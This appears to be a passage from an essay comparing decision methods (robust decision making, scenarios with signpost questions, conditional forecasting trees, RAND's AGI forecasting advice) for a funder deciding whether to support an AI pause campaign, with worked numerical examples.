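They can then test the revised plan in the same way, and stop when they are satisfied.

In 2007, RAND helped a water agency in Southern California re-examine a long-range plan that ignored climate change. The researchers tested the plan in 200 cases and counted it as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. It failed in about 120, mainly when three things happened together: rain and snow fell by at least 10%, less water soaked through to the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected.

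The agency chose an adaptive plan, which sets out immediate steps, something to monitor, and a response if it changes. Every five years, the agency would compare projected supply with demand and do more if the gap had passed a set threshold. Adding these reviews to the original plan cut the number of failures to about 30, and extra recycling and water storage cut it to 25. According to Lempert and colleagues, even people who doubted climate change supported the analysis, because nobody had to agree on how likely it was.

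Probabilities mattered more when RAND studied federal terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack, and estimated that the programme would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the two that mattered most were how much Congress would pay and the probability of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses. The programme saved taxpayers money under most combinations of the two.

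The researchers still needed an estimate of the chance of an attack, which they took from a risk-modelling company. But they could ask how wrong that estimate would have to be to change the answer, which is easier than estimating the chance accurately. A funder could ask the same question about the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

### Twenty futures for the pause campaign

The earlier example of two AI companies can serve as a small model. Without a pause, the overall risk of catastrophe is 6.5%. If the careful company pauses, the risk depends on how much it reduces the danger of its own system and how likely the careless company is to overtake it. The table shows how many percentage points a pause adds to the overall risk, so a negative number means that the pause lowers it. For simplicity, suppose the campaign makes a pause slightly more likely and has no other effects.

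| Risk if the careful company is first | Careless company first: 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.8 | −1.9 | −1.0 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 2% | −2.1 | −1.3 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| 3% | −1.4 | −0.7 | 0 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| 4% | −0.7 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +1.1 | +1.7 |

A pause does harm in 8 of the 20 cases, and in all 8 the careless company has at least a 50% chance of being first. If its chance is 40% or less, a pause helps even when the safety work achieves little. The funder could therefore support only a campaign for a pause that begins once the main competitors have signed up and inspectors can check on them. If no pause began until those conditions were met, and meeting them kept the careless company's chance at 40% or below, the campaign would do no harm in any of the 20 cases. But a government might respond to the campaign by pausing only its own companies.

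The funder still has to judge probabilities when deciding which columns to include. Without the 70% column, a pause does harm in 4 of 16 cases. If columns for 80% and 90% are added to the full table, it does harm in 16 of 28. Reading these figures as a 25% and a 57% chance of harm would assume that every case in the table is equally likely.

The funder could avoid counting cases by comparing the most regret each option could cause, where regret is the gap between an option's result and that of the better option, and choosing the option with the smaller maximum. In the table, a pause can raise the risk by at most 1.7 points, while not pausing can miss a reduction of up to 2.8 points, so this rule favours a pause. But if the table included 90%, a pause could raise the risk by up to 2.9 points, and the rule would favour not pausing. Someone who leaves out 90% as too far-fetched is therefore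 making a judgment about probability that decides the result, although no probability appears in the calculation.

The method also works best when there are many options. RAND compared six alternatives to the water agency's plan. A funder who can only approve or reject a grant to one organisation may learn exactly when the grant would do harm but be unable to do anything about it.

### Scenarios with short-range questions

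Robust decision making usually relies on a model that turns assumptions into results, and nobody has a good one for an AI treaty. Scenario planners instead write stories about several different futures and how each could have come about. Herman Kahn, whose list of technologies for the year 2000 did badly, thought that scenarios could give people "ersatz experience" of situations without precedent, according to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020).

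Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose combining scenarios with forecasts. Axios quotes their complaint that scenarios often give "too panoramic a view" of the future, while the view from forecasting is "too narrow". They suggest writing a cluster of short-range questions for each scenario, so that the answers show which future is becoming more likely. In slides on strategic foresight from Treasurers Roundtable (2021), such questions are called "signposts" and must pass a "clairvoyance test" for precision. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, while "Will I fall in love?" is too vague.

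A funder might imagine three futures: governments negotiate a pause after a serious incident, they race, or AI progress stalls. For the first, it could ask forecasters whether any large country will propose inspecting data centres by next June, and whether two rival governments will publish a joint definition of a dangerous model. The forecasters would update their answers every month. *A Better Crystal Ball*, a page advertising Good Judgment's forecasting services, quotes the promise that policymakers would get a range of conceivable futures and regular updates on which was likely to emerge.

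This puts the probabilities on the kinds of questions that forecasters have a good record on. But someone still has to judge how strongly each answer favours one scenario over another, and as with the four AI outcomes in the XPT, several answers that share a cause may provide little more evidence than one. If nobody imagined the future that actually happens, there will be no questions about it.

### Trees of conditional questions

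A conditional tree estimates how much near-term events would change the probability of a distant outcome. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 21 experts and 3 superforecasters, usually lasting about an hour each. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named earlier events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would change this estimate a lot, and said what their new estimate would be if each event happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters judged how much they would learn from each.

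The funder could build a small tree for the pause campaign. Suppose it puts the chance of a pause treaty by 2040 at 5%, and the chance that some national legislature will vote on a pause bill by the end of 2027 at 20%. If a vote would lead it to raise its treaty estimate to 13%, then to be consistent it would have to lower that estimate to 3% if there were no vote.

Let *c* be the chance of the vote, *p* the current estimate for the treaty, and *p₁* and *p₀* the estimates after a yes and a no. The expected Brier score of the treaty forecast is now *p*(1 − *p*), and learning about the vote would improve it by this fraction:

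c(1 − c)(p₁ − p₀)² / (p(1 − p))

For the vote, that fraction is 3.4%. Suppose the campaign's mailing list also has an even chance of doubling, and the funder's estimate for the treaty would be 5.5% if it doubled and 4.5% if it didn't. The fraction for the mailing list is then 0.05%, so the vote is 64 times as informative. A funder following the tree would pay for a year of work, ask forecasters about the vote, and largely ignore the mailing list when deciding whether to renew the grant, even though the mailing list is easier to track.

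All the numbers in the tree are probabilities, and the least certain are those that link a vote in 2027 to a treaty in 2040. The 10% cut-off also excludes unlikely events that might matter more than anything on the list. The vote wouldn't show whether the campaign had caused it, or whether a treaty would be good. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links in their trees to be causal.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a "warning shot" by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if a warning shot happened as if it didn't. A reader of the institute's summary asked why, since such an event might also persuade governments to act and so reduce the risk.

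The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts might not have expected this kind of warning to prompt a useful response. In its adversarial collaboration, the institute had asked about warning shots that killed many people or caused a lot of damage, and the concerned group would have lowered its estimate of the risk after those. The same kind of people expected one type of warning to be bad news and the other to be good news, which matters for a campaign that hopes to use a triggering event.

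### RAND's advice on forecasts of AGI

Sarma and colleagues take a similar approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in their 2026 review for RAND. They point out that nobody can check the calibration of AGI forecasts, because AGI hasn't arrived. They therefore advise governments to use the forecasts to build scenarios rather than plan around a single date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI the same way. Planners would choose plausible scenarios that would have large consequences and that nobody has prepared for enough. Calling a scenario plausible is again a judgment about probability, but a rougher one than predicting a date.

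They consider trends in computing power and investment fairly reliable, and recommend forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. They cite an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on one platform underestimated progress by the widest margins. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Tournaments like this could at least show which kind of forecaster learns fastest about AI.

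Sarma and colleagues also propose triggers for reconsidering a plan. If AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or substantially automate more than half of AI research, people who assumed that AGI was far off should reconsider. The right trigger depends on the policy. Security measures should be triggered by what a system can do, even before its release, while help for displaced workers can wait for visible effects on jobs, provided governments have built the programmes in advance.

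These are reasons to reassess, and Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached the top of benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People may also disagree about whether a threshold has been reached. One company might say that AI has automated a research project if it wrote most of the code, while another might say so only if it also chose the experiments. A company may also abandon a response it committed to in advance, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

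*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes using forecasts to trigger regulation, because Abaluck fears that a trigger based on proven capabilities would come too late. Several AI models with access to companies' code and training runs would estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next 1 to 12 months if development continued. If the chance rose too high, regulators would pause development until it fell. Abaluck would first test the models on more frequent events, such as release dates and benchmark results, but accuracy on those may not carry over to disasters. He doesn't set a threshold, though he says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would clearly require action. He also accepts that the forecasts can show that regulators should act without showing which action they should take.

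According to Sarma and colleagues, attracting investment is only one way that forecasts of AGI can influence what they predict. Forecasts of a late date may make governments complacent, while a widely shared date can help companies and governments coordinate their preparations. Triggers can affect behaviour too. A company that knows regulators will step in when AI automates half of its research has a reason to report just under half. If the funder promised more money once a legislature voted on a pause, the campaign might push for an early vote it was certain to lose.

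A pause campaign also doesn't fit their idea of a robust investment, one that is useful whenever AGI arrives, such as training people to evaluate AI systems. They say that strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if AGI is close. The same is probably true of a near-term pause, so the funder still needs a view on when AGI will arrive.

Language models wrote most of the RAND review. Researchers gave outlines to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5, then checked and revised the drafts over many rounds. They report removing claims stated more confidently than in their sources and references to papers that didn't exist. They say any remaining errors don't materially affect the conclusions. They missed the mistaken comparison of experts with non-experts, but the advice about scenarios and triggers doesn't depend on it.

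### Whether these methods improve decisions

If ensembles need evidence that their success carries over to one-off decisions, so do the alternatives. The water agency's failures fell from 120 to 25, but both numbers came from the same model, so both are wrong if it left out something important. Lempert and colleagues also report that other water agencies adopted the method and that Congress renewed the insurance programme. This suggests that people found the analysis persuasive, but they might have decided just as well without it.

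No controlled study seems to have assigned some organisations to use robust decision making and others not to, then compared how their real decisions turned out. Its developers say its effects still need more extensive evaluation. This kind of analysis is hard to test because its users don't claim to predict anything. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falklands, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues to predict the war with the combat simulations they favoured. The colleagues declined, saying that the models were for insight.

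The evidence on scenarios comes closer to a test of a decision method. Scenarios didn't improve the experts' forecasts in Tetlock's first project, but the Good Judgment Project's short course on scenarios improved forecasts somewhat. Neither project measured whether people made better decisions.

RAND has also run exercises in which people advise the US government on how to respond to AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response. The exercises usefully revealed a belief that divided the participants, but they couldn't show who was right.

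The evidence on conditional trees is about how informative their questions are. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with 10 popular ones from forecasting sites. Among questions that will settle by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative, measured by how much eight superforecasters expected to learn from the answers. Those expectations were based partly on snap judgments, and nobody knows yet whether the superforecasters would be right to change their minds in that way. Even the best question would remove only about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast the extinction question and four of the best indicators, so a larger group's views may be available by 2030.

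No experiment seems to have tested cluster thinking either, by randomly assigning people to it or to sequence thinking and comparing their decisions.

A supporter of ensembles can fairly reply that a method with imperfect evidence may still be better than one with none. Averaged forecasts have beaten most individual ones on world events, borders 25 years ahead, and experimental results. None of those was a decision about AI strategy, but scenarios and robust decision making have no comparable record on any kind of question. If the funder needs a number, that record is a good reason to ask a panel for it.

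But the funder can learn something from the table of 20 futures without a trial. Given the model, arithmetic shows that the sign depends mainly on whether the careless company's chance of being first exceeds about 50%. A panel could then estimate that chance, so the funder can use both methods. Unfortunately, the estimate is about what would happen after a pause, so nobody can score it unless a pause happens.

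### When caution does harm

Users of adaptive plans often prefer small, reversible steps and wait for more information before taking larger ones. This seems sensible when they don't know whether an action is good or bad. But people disagree about which option is the cautious one. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep its long-term options open. They say their strategy doesn't include restricting the pace of progress. Supporters of a pause could share both aims and argue that slowing down is the best way to achieve them.

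Sarma and colleagues describe a similar dispute about preparing early. If AGI comes soon, governments that didn't prepare could face disaster, while governments that prepared too early would mostly have spent money on useful expertise. But premature regulation can entrench large companies and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. They add that the argument for preparing early could justify almost any amount of precaution.

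Waiting can also reduce a grant's benefit. Suppose a grant has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Making the grant now is worth 2 units on average. If the funder could wait a year, learn whether the grant would do good, and make it only if so, waiting would be worth 6 units on average, provided the delay did no damage. If the delay destroyed half the benefit, waiting would be worth 3 units, still better than granting now. If it destroyed 80%, waiting would be worth 1.2 units, which is worse.

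PauseAI is about to run out of funds, so delaying a grant by a year could destroy most of what the grant would achieve. The funder might also learn very little in that year about whether the campaign does good. A small grant could keep the organisation going, but it could also do harm.

To decide whether to wait, the funder also needs the probability that the grant does good, which it was trying to do without. If that probability is 50%, making the grant now is worth nothing on average, so waiting is better even if it loses nearly all the benefit. If it is 80%, waiting is better only if it loses less than a quarter of the benefit.
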